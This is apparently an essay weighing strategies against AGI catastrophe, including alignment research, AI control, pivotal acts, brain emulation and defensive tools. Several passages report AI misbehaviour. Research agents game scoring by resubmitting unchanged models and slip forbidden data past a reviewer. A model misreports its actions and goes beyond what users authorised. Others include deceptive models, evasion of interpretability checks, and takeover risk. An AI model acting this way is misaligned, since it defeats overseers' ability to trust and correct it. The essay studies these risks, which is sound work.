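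A commenter replied that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." People who favour pivotal acts usually expect institutions such as the United Nations to ignore the danger, so telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations does not help. Another commenter suggested that political and technical ability can partly replace each other, so a group that can win broad support needs a less powerful AI than a group that cannot persuade anyone.

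Events since 2022 give Critch some support, because politicians and the public have taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected, though that is still far short of enforcing a halt.

In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch argues that many institutions could bring about a decisive change together. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to disable computers running rogue AI. Different countries and companies would build the parts. He thinks this would be safer than one group acting alone because the world would change gradually and fewer people would feel threatened.

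Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the idea sounded less frightening only because it was vague. Somebody would have to monitor the world's computers and decide what to do about countries that refused. Another commenter thought the pulse devices might have to be missiles, in which case a false alarm could mean firing one at another country. MIRI's 2025 draft treaty adds much of the detail Critch's example lacks. It shares responsibility among governments, as Critch wanted, but it still relies on force in the end.

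A broader criticism of pivotal acts is that one heroic action rarely solves a complicated problem. *Pivotal acts means something specific* replies that a rule this general doesn't help people recognize exceptions. That is a fair answer to the general rule, but it doesn't address Critch's specific predictions about distrust and haste.

Success would create a different problem by giving a few people control of the AGI. Yudkowsky expected that the first task-directed AGI could not defend itself against a true superintelligence, so its operators would have to watch every other AGI project closely. It would be simpler and safer for them to use their own system for any further work that needed an AGI. They could then veto whole brain emulation (WBE) or human enhancement for everyone. They could also deny emulated people any rights, which he thought might be much worse than extinction.

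### Would the AI already have to be aligned?

Yudkowsky argues in the MIRI essay that a limited AI would be useful only if it could do something that people cannot already do themselves and that would stop every other group from building a catastrophic AI. He argues that no AI that is safe merely because it is weak could do this. An AI powerful enough to help would have to be aligned, so people could not use it to avoid the alignment problem.

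He would consider an AGI aligned enough if it could carry out a pivotal act with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks developers are not on course to achieve even that.

The argument creates a circular dependency for any protective technology that only an AGI could develop in time. People want the technology because alignment is unsolved, but they would have to align an AGI to get it. Aligning an AGI well enough for one task may be easier than aligning one that acts on its own indefinitely, which is why MIRI proposed a limited system. If so, people could use a limited AGI before solving the full alignment problem, but they would still have to solve the easier one first.

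Whole brain emulation (WBE) shows how much of the problem would remain. Arbital's *Faithful simulation* considers an AGI ordered to upload a person and run the emulation. If the AGI made a tiny but consistent mistake about serotonin, a chemical that carries signals in the brain, the emulated person might become a psychopath. Random mistakes would matter less because they would mostly cancel out. If a million synapses are each wrong by one unit in random directions, the total error will typically be about a thousand units, the square root of a million. If the errors are all in the same direction, the total will be a million units. Each synapse could pass an accuracy test in both cases.

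Testing whole emulated brains would catch more errors, but it could mean creating millions of people, running each for ten seconds and then deleting them. According to Arbital, it would be better to test only neurons and small pieces of cortex, in a way that guaranteed the whole brain was accurate. Christiano suggests training a second AI to tell the simulation from the real thing, while the first tries to make them indistinguishable. The reply on the page calls this promising, but warns that tests on small pieces might miss errors that together gave the emulated person an 80% chance of schizophrenia. If the second AI were as capable as the first, it might also detect a difference in every simulation that runs fast enough to be useful, even the good ones. Christiano adds that it might fail to recognise a bad one.

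People want emulations partly because they would trust a copy of a human more than an AI. If an AGI made the copy, they would have to trust the AGI first.

### Tasks whose results people can check

People could use an untrusted AI more safely if they could check its work. Yudkowsky doubts that checking would be enough for a pivotal act. The AI would be useful because it knew things people did not, so they could not predict everything its plan would do.

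That reasoning is persuasive for a complicated plan, but some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to give 8,051 takes some searching. Once someone proposes 83 and 97, anyone can confirm the answer with a single multiplication, without having to trust the person who proposed it.

Arbital's safest example uses this difference. People would choose theorems in advance, and an AI would produce proofs that a simple program could check. The program would then discard the proofs, so people would learn only that each theorem was provable. Arbital sees no obvious way to save the world with this system. The system could still help with one of Buterin's defences by proving that critical software meets its specification, but that would not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

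| Task for the AI | How people could check the result | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that software matches its description | Run a simple proof checker | Mistakes in the description |
| Find a flaw in software | Reproduce the flaw and test the repair | Other flaws that the AI did not report |
| Design a better air filter | Measure the particles it removes | Parts that wear out sooner than expected |
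| Forecast events over the next few months | Wait and compare the forecasts with what happened | Errors about events with no precedent |
| Design a vaccine | Test it on animals and then people | Rare or delayed harm |
| Emulate a person | Test small parts and compare behaviour | Small errors that add up, or changed values |
| Plan a pivotal act | Very little until someone carries it out | Almost anything |

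The easiest results to check are mostly those that would lower the yearly risk without ending the acute risk period. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that no safe, weak pivotal act exists. But tools that fall short of a pivotal act can still be worth having. For example, ten tools that each removed 3% of the remaining risk would together reduce a total risk of 26% to about 19%, as long as they did not all fail for the same reason.

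### Using AI much like today's

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that people who work on existential risk should speed up the AI applications that would help most, instead of waiting for companies to build them. They suggest that about 30% of the field should already be focusing on this. They do not test whether the tools work.

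Some of the tools would improve people's judgement. A forecasting system could warn of new dangers, and if it had a good record, rival governments might come to accept its forecasts. One measure of that record is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Averaging the scores over hundreds of questions would reveal a bad forecaster, but it would reveal much less about a system that gave honest forecasts on ordinary questions and a misleading one on the question that mattered most.

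Other systems could check facts or look for mistakes in an argument. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt imagine an AI that works out how each new piece of information affects the rest of a large database and flags any strategy that people should reconsider. Few organisations could afford to have staff do this continually, but AI might make it cheap.

AI could also help groups reach agreements. Suppose one government would accept up to 20 foreign inspectors at a data centre and another would be satisfied with 12, but neither wants to reveal its limit. A negotiating system that both trusted could privately compare the two numbers and propose a figure between them. It could also search through far more possible treaties than human negotiators have time to consider. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also suggest AI arms inspectors that could examine secret code and report only whether it broke the rules.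 Both governments would need to be confident that the inspector was not leaking secrets or working for the other side, and ensuring that is a smaller but still unsolved alignment problem.

They also recommend AI tools to counter specific dangers, such as tools that protect computer systems, screen DNA orders and detect outbreaks early. Their recommendations include automated alignment research.

These tools could also do harm. Forethought warns that better coordination could help a small group seize and keep power. Tools that let people make unbreakable commitments could start a race to threaten others first, or bind humanity to a choice before it knew enough to choose well.

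### Why a few months could matter

Companies will build many of these applications anyway. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think outsiders might speed up the most profitable ones by only weeks or a few months, but could speed up tools that few customers would pay for by many months or even years. They argue that small gains matter when AI is improving quickly. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, a defender whose tools are six months out of date can automate tasks only about a third as long as an attacker with the newest AI can. If it doubled every two years, the defender could automate tasks 84% as long as the attacker could.

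A small speedup could also put a defence ahead of the danger it addresses. Suppose an AI that can design new pathogens will arrive in 12 months and a system that can recognise its designs will arrive in 15. Developing the recognition system three months faster would close the gap.

The value of closing a gap depends on when an attack is likely. If the risk is 1% in each unprotected month, closing a three-month gap lowers the total risk by about 3 percentage points. Shortening a 24-month gap to 21 months lowers it by about 2.4 points, which is nearly as good. But if someone is likely to attack as soon as they can, shortening the long gap would achieve almost nothing, while closing the short one could prevent the attack.

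People could speed up a tool's development by collecting examples for an AI to learn from, such as records of serious errors in past decisions. They could also create tests that grade the AI's work, since developers tend to improve whatever they can measure. Software built around an existing model can help it complete a particular job, even if the next model makes that software obsolete. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also want AI companies to reserve computing power for protective work. For some tools, the main obstacle will be that institutions don't trust them or aren't ready to use them. For example, a system that detects new diseases gives no protection while health agencies are still deciding whether to buy it.

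A single group can start on this strategy without its rivals' permission, whereas delaying a dangerous application often requires wide agreement. But the same work could speed up dangerous AI. For example, a test that helps developers build a better AI negotiator for peace talks would also help them build one for a criminal.

### Tools that inform can also mislead

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, shows how serious the danger of misuse could be. The researchers recruited 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue most persuasively. They spent an average of eight paid hours preparing and could earn bonuses for persuading people.

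The debaters shifted people's attitudes by 8.3 percentage points relative to a control group. The AI's effect was 4.6 points larger (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1), or about one and a half times the debaters' effect. The debaters had experience, time to prepare and a financial incentive, so a lack of effort is unlikely to explain the gap. The conversations were written and about policy, so the result does not show that an AI could persuade a security guard to open a door or a government to sign a treaty.

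Changing someone's mind also doesn't necessarily improve their judgement. The researchers recruited debaters partly because earlier work had found that conversations full of facts and arguments can be especially persuasive. A fact-checking assistant would need the same skill to correct false beliefs, but someone else could use it to spread them. People therefore could not treat the assistant's persuasiveness as evidence that it was right. Better evidence would come from its record on forecasts whose outcomes are known and from independent checks of a random sample of its claims.

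## How do these options compare with alignment research?

People would have little need for most of these technologies if alignment research were about to succeed. By late 2026, researchers had become quite good at correcting faults they could measure, but a new OpenAI model had just been more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. The technologies would also have to arrive in time, since even one that would work better than alignment research is no use if it comes twenty years too late.

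### Alignment research in late 2026

AI systems can now do some alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip and shared their results.

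Chen and colleagues scored a method by how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score it closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

Each failure had three to five tests, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the shares (the nth root of the product of n shares). A method that closed 90%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three tests would score 33%, compared with an ordinary average of 47%. If any test showed no improvement, the overall score was zero, so an agent could not succeed by mastering one test. Chen and colleagues also hid one test for each failure from the agents, and rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

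On all ten failures, the leading method improved the model's score on the hidden test. The methods chosen for further checks also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 human researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures the humans worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not test and improve their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and so probably owed something to luck. But the agents were much cheaper, at about $4 an hour each in model fees, compared with $150 for a human. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost less than $1,000, plus the cost of the chips used for training.

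In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Over about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set raised the model's score on a simulated audit to 65%, while the version Anthropic released, after much more alignment training, scored 72%. If a weaker model could reliably align a stronger one, each generation could help align the next. However, the audit covered only the ten known failures, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether such improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

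A monitor also found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in a few it disguised forbidden training data to get it past a reviewer. The true rate could be higher, since the monitor might have missed some cases. Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, but that future agents might.

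The agents could only improve what they had a test for. There is no test for a failure that nobody has seen yet, and a failure that appears only after days of independent work is slow and expensive to test for. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a July meeting by the research organisation FAR.AI, also describes serious weaknesses in existing tests. Models can learn to evade tools that examine their internal workings, and evaluators often give a model far less computing power than it has in real use.

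Good tests can reveal problems before a model is released. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model sometimes failed to report its actions accurately and went beyond what users had authorised (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the decision involved a trade-off, because the new model was less likely to give up when a task became difficult but more likely to carry on without permission. Companies will keep facing this problem because customers want persistence.

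The tests caught the fault before the public could use the model, and OpenAI acted on the results, but the delay was short. *AI #195*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November. A month or two may be enough to train away particular faults, but it is probably not enough to learn why training produces them. In December, Zvi's *AI #197* covered OpenAI's decision to allow some embedded evaluators, outsiders who check a company's models from inside the company. They might find faults that OpenAI's staff miss.

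Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human ratings, finds progress on known failures much less reassuring. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that training rewards models for high scores, and that penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He thinks none of the available fixes is reliable yet. He would put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Hidden tests like those in the Anthropic study are a partial answer, because a model cannot simply learn to pass them, but they work less well if the model can recognise that it is being tested.

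### Five tests

A technology has to arrive in time, either before anyone builds a catastrophic AI or during a halt, and it has to remove a substantial part of the risk. It is especially valuable if it still helps when alignment fails, because people would need it most then. It should not bring dangerous AI closer. Extra money or talent also has to make a difference, which it may not if the work is already well funded or the obstacle is political.

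| Option | Ready in time? | Risk it could remove | Helps if alignment fails? | Speeds up dangerous AI? | What extra money or talent adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation | Unlikely before the late 2040s | A lot, if one careful group gets it first | Yes, if emulated people enforce a halt | Possibly, through partial emulations | Little if AGI comes soon |
| Intelligence amplification | Small gains now; strong methods probably from the 2050s | A lot, if enhanced people solve alignment | Only by improving policy and other defences | Possibly, if enhanced people join AI companies | Could bring strong genetic methods forward by years |
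| Verified limits on AI | Inspections now; secure chips in two to five years | Most of it while the limits hold | Yes | No | A lot for research; little without political agreement |
| Defensive technologies | Masks now; better buildings and software over years | Some, mostly from misuse and weaker AI | Yes, but probably not against superintelligence | Mostly no; tools that find software flaws might | A lot, especially for stockpiles and early detection |
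| Limited AI systems | Simple tools now; decisive ones only near AGI | A little per tool; most of it for a pivotal act | Yes for results people can check; no for a pivotal act | Often | Months or years for tools with few customers |
| Alignment research | Methods for known failures now; unknown for superintelligence | Most of the risk from misaligned AI; less from misuse | Partly, by warning people that a model is dangerous | Sometimes, by making AI more useful | A lot for new ideas and tests; agents can do some of the rest |

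A very bad score on timing cancels good scores elsewhere, because an emulation that arrives after a catastrophe removes no risk, however good it is. Verification scores well on every criterion that engineers can influence, but its value depends on governments. Masks have neither problem, but they would protect people from only some of the dangers.

One clear advantage of alignment research over the alternatives is that developers can use partial progress immediately. A training method that makes today's models more honest is useful even if it fails on superintelligence. Partial progress towards a human emulation is much less useful and may be dangerous, as *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues.

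### How much the date of AGI matters

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades. In a poll in autumn 2023, most researchers at MIRI estimated when AGI would arrive, and their median answer was nine years (2032). They had chosen to work at an organisation concerned about AGI, so they may expect it sooner than other experts do. Even so, one researcher thought it would take 52 years (until about 2075).

Zvi wrote in November 2026 that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed down, but also that they might not.

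To see how much this disagreement matters, consider an imaginary technology due in 2046. Its expected benefit, in percentage points of existential risk, is

value = P × U × R − H

P is the chance that the technology arrives before AGI, U is the chance that people then use it well, R is the risk it removes if they do, and H is the harm done by research that also speeds up AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that U is 40%, R is 10 percentage points and H is 0.5 points.

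Both arrival dates are uncertain. Suppose the gap between them follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years. If the central forecast for AGI is 2032, the technology is expected 14 years after AGI and has about an 8% chance of arriving first. If the forecast is 2050, a date chosen for illustration, the chance is about 66%. The middle row adds a halt that delays AGI by ten years.

| Central forecast for AGI | Chance the technology comes first | Benefit before harm | Value after harm |
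|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 8% | 0.3 points | −0.2 points |
| 2032, delayed to 2042 by a halt | 34% | 1.4 points | +0.9 points |
| 2050 | 66% | 2.6 points | +2.1 points |

With these inputs, research on the technology does more harm than good if the central forecast for AGI is earlier than about the middle of 2034. The halt makes a harmful project worthwhile without improving the technology. If people needed five years to put the technology to use, the values would fall to about −0.4, +0.2 and +1.3 points.

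One donation rarely decides whether a technology ever exists, so a donor needs a different calculation. Suppose a donation brings the technology forward by a year, from 2046 to 2045. Its chance of arriving before AGI rises by 1.6 percentage points under the 2032 forecast and by 3.6 under the 2050 forecast. Before counting any harm, the donation therefore lowers the risk by about 0.06 points under the 2032 forecast and 0.14 under the 2050 forecast. If spending the same money on alignment research would lower the risk by 0.1 points, alignment would be the better choice under the 2032 forecast and the technology would be better under the 2050 forecast.

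The total benefit is eight times larger under the 2050 forecast than under the 2032 forecast, but the benefit of this donation is only a little over twice as large. The donation's benefit would differ much more between the forecasts for someone more confident about the dates. With a standard deviation of five years, the donation would raise the chance that the technology arrives first by 0.2 percentage points under the 2032 forecast and by more than five percentage points under the 2050 forecast.

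### Alignment first or a halt first?

People who put alignment first can argue that most other paths only postpone the problem. MIRI says it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence, so even supporters of a halt expect somebody to solve alignment eventually. Giving more researchers a chance to solve it now might make a long halt unnecessary.

They also doubt that slow progress so far means the problem is too hard. The reader who objected to MIRI's 2024 update on these grounds compared alignment researchers to nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they believed carried light. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never took the final step, because they would not give up their old ideas of space and time. The reader therefore wanted more funding for people whose approaches did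 not share the field's assumptions. Progress can come suddenly after years of failure, as it did in physics, but the physicists had no deadline, and their example gives no reason to expect a breakthrough before AGI.

A related strategy is to keep the most responsible AI companies in the lead, so that whoever builds the most powerful systems will also use the best alignment methods. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* contrasts this with persuading developers to stop advancing AI. But a responsible company has to keep making its AI more capable to stay ahead, which pressures its rivals to do the same.

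MIRI prioritizes a halt because it expects alignment research to fail without one. A commenter defending MIRI's strategy wrote that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they thought researchers could solve alignment in time. Another commenter warned that if MIRI's public case relied on alignment being very hard, any apparent progress could destroy its credibility, even if the progress was not real. The Anthropic study could have this effect, although it does not address the failures that worry MIRI most.

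Christiano thinks a slowdown should probably begin now, though he still works on alignment. He wants developers and governments to have the security and risk management they would need to stop later, when stopping matters most. This is more modest than the halt MIRI proposes, which could last for decades.

American politics has moved towards limits on AI, but not as far as a halt. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

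Wiblin thinks Congress could pass narrower measures sooner, such as stronger controls on chip exports and rules to stop the theft of AI models. In the same elections, voters in ten states decided questions about data centres and backed new restrictions or rejected new developments in 44 of the 45 cases with complete counts. The Center for AI Safety points out that the campaigns have mostly been about noise, electricity bills and the environment. It also expects companies blocked in one state to build in another.

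### Todd's portfolio

Todd would rather not assume that one side of these disputes is right. In 2026 he listed eleven priorities, which he chose by looking for actions that would help, or at least do little harm, according to many different views. He then favoured those that too few people were working on, especially if they would help in the most dangerous scenarios.

Todd's first priority is to speed up research on alignment and on controlling AI that may be misaligned, before AI begins to speed up its own development. His list of priorities also includes independent testing of AI, emergency plans with an off switch, preparation for an international slowdown, better security at AI companies, and protection against engineered pandemics. He wants people to prepare to use AI for all of this work. His other priorities are preventing any group from gaining unchecked power, preparing for life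 after AGI, training more people, and improving the list.

Brain emulation and intelligence amplification are not on the list. Emulation would probably fail his test, because experts disagree about whether it would reduce the risk. Amplification is more likely to pass, but its benefits depend on AGI arriving late.

The economic case for funding several fields is that the first person in a neglected field usually achieves more than the thousandth. If four fields are equally promising and the benefit in each grows with the square root of spending, dividing $400 million equally among them would achieve twice as much as giving it all to one. Todd estimates that thousands of people work full-time on the problems he prioritizes, compared with more than 100,000 who are speeding up AI, so most of these fields still have room to grow.

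A portfolio works less well if one strategy is necessary for survival. If MIRI is right that only a halt will work, money spent on the other priorities is mostly wasted unless it also makes a halt more likely. Looking for broad agreement can also exclude an option that is excellent on one view and harmful on another. Todd accepts that any item on his list could make things worse, so he includes more research on strategy.

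### The case against funding brain emulation

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is the most negative about a single option, whole brain emulation. Its author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. The memo quotes Max Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, as hoping for a first human emulation by the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Schons adds that it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer.

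AGI would speed up work on brain emulation, but people would still have to grow neurons, test the method on mice, and slice and scan a human brain. The memo estimates that this would take at least about six months after AGI, and more realistically over a year. Emulations could therefore help only if AI development were halted while people built them.

The memo estimates that spending $100 million before AGI would bring emulations forward by about 0.3 months. That matters only if the halt would have collapsed during exactly that time. If the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and emulations take T months to build, the probability that a gain of Δ months makes the difference is roughly

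Δ × h × e^(−hT)

This is largest when h = 1/T, because a very stable halt would last long enough anyway and a very unstable one would collapse long before anyone finished. If T is 12 months, the maximum is about 0.9%. The memo uses 0.3% because the halt is unlikely to be exactly that fragile.

It then assumes a 10% chance that emulations would be useful, a 10% chance of a halt if they were, and a benefit of 10 percentage points if they arrived in time. Multiplying these figures gives the reduction of 0.0003 percentage points mentioned above. The first $10 million would achieve about half as much as $100 million, or about five times as much per dollar. According to the memo, an investment of that size might be worth making, but $1 billion would not be.

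According to the memo, emulations are also unlikely to be fast or cheap. Each would need about 20,000 H100 chips, cost $40,000 an hour and run at no more than about five times human speed. That would greatly weaken Salamon's argument about using a lead over rivals. A three-month lead provides 25 years of working time at a hundred times human speed, but only 15 months at five times. Better software might reduce the cost, though nobody knows by how much.

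The verdict is persuasive if AGI comes soon. If it comes around 2050, emulations might arrive first, and the memo's calculation leaves that case out. Its probabilities are also guesses. Raising both of the 10% figures to 30% would make the benefit nine times larger. It would then slightly exceed the harm, which is about 0.002 percentage points if losing a year before AGI does one percentage point of harm. Even then, the field would be too small to spend much money quickly. Fewer than 500 people work specifically on brain emulation, and according to the memo, investment would probably have almost no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away.

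A cheaper option would be to fund research on whether people should pursue whole brain emulation at all. In *Whole brain emulation*, 80,000 Hours says it knows of nobody working full-time on that question.

### When the options help one another

A halt would give alignment researchers more time, and their progress would make the halt worthwhile. Most of the experiments in the Anthropic study could continue under MIRI's draft treaty. Half an hour of training on one chip uses roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 1/5,000 of the level at which the draft would require approval. The draft's limits on research into better training methods might still cause difficulties. A halt would also stop researchers from studying more capable systems, so they would have less evidence about whether their methods would work on superintelligence.

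Better protection for model files helps almost every strategy, since a stolen or escaped model could undermine them all. Alignment research would make AI tools more trustworthy, and those tools could then speed up alignment research. People would still need to check the tools' work independently, since an AI that cheats could pass its faults on to the next AI.

Some of these options compete with alignment research for staff. Todd thinks engineers and operations staff are rapidly becoming the main shortage in alignment and control. Verification, computer security and AI tools for defence need many of the same engineers, so a new project in one field may take staff from another. Mask factories and wastewater laboratories mostly employ different people. Emulation and genetic research do too, although they may still compete with alignment for donors.

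Whether these options compete with alignment research therefore depends partly on who funds them. A government that buys respirators from its health budget is unlikely to spend less on alignment as a result, but a foundation with a fixed budget for existential risk may have to choose between the two. A foundation that funds AI agents may also have to choose if the agents use computing power that would otherwise go to human researchers.

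Some options take decades, so people have to start them before they know whether there will be enough time. A donor who is sure that AGI will arrive by 2032 has little reason to fund a child's genetic enhancement, while one who expects it in 2050 or later may have a strong reason. Someone who thinks both dates are possible could fund alignment and defence for the early case and put a smaller amount into amplification for the late one.
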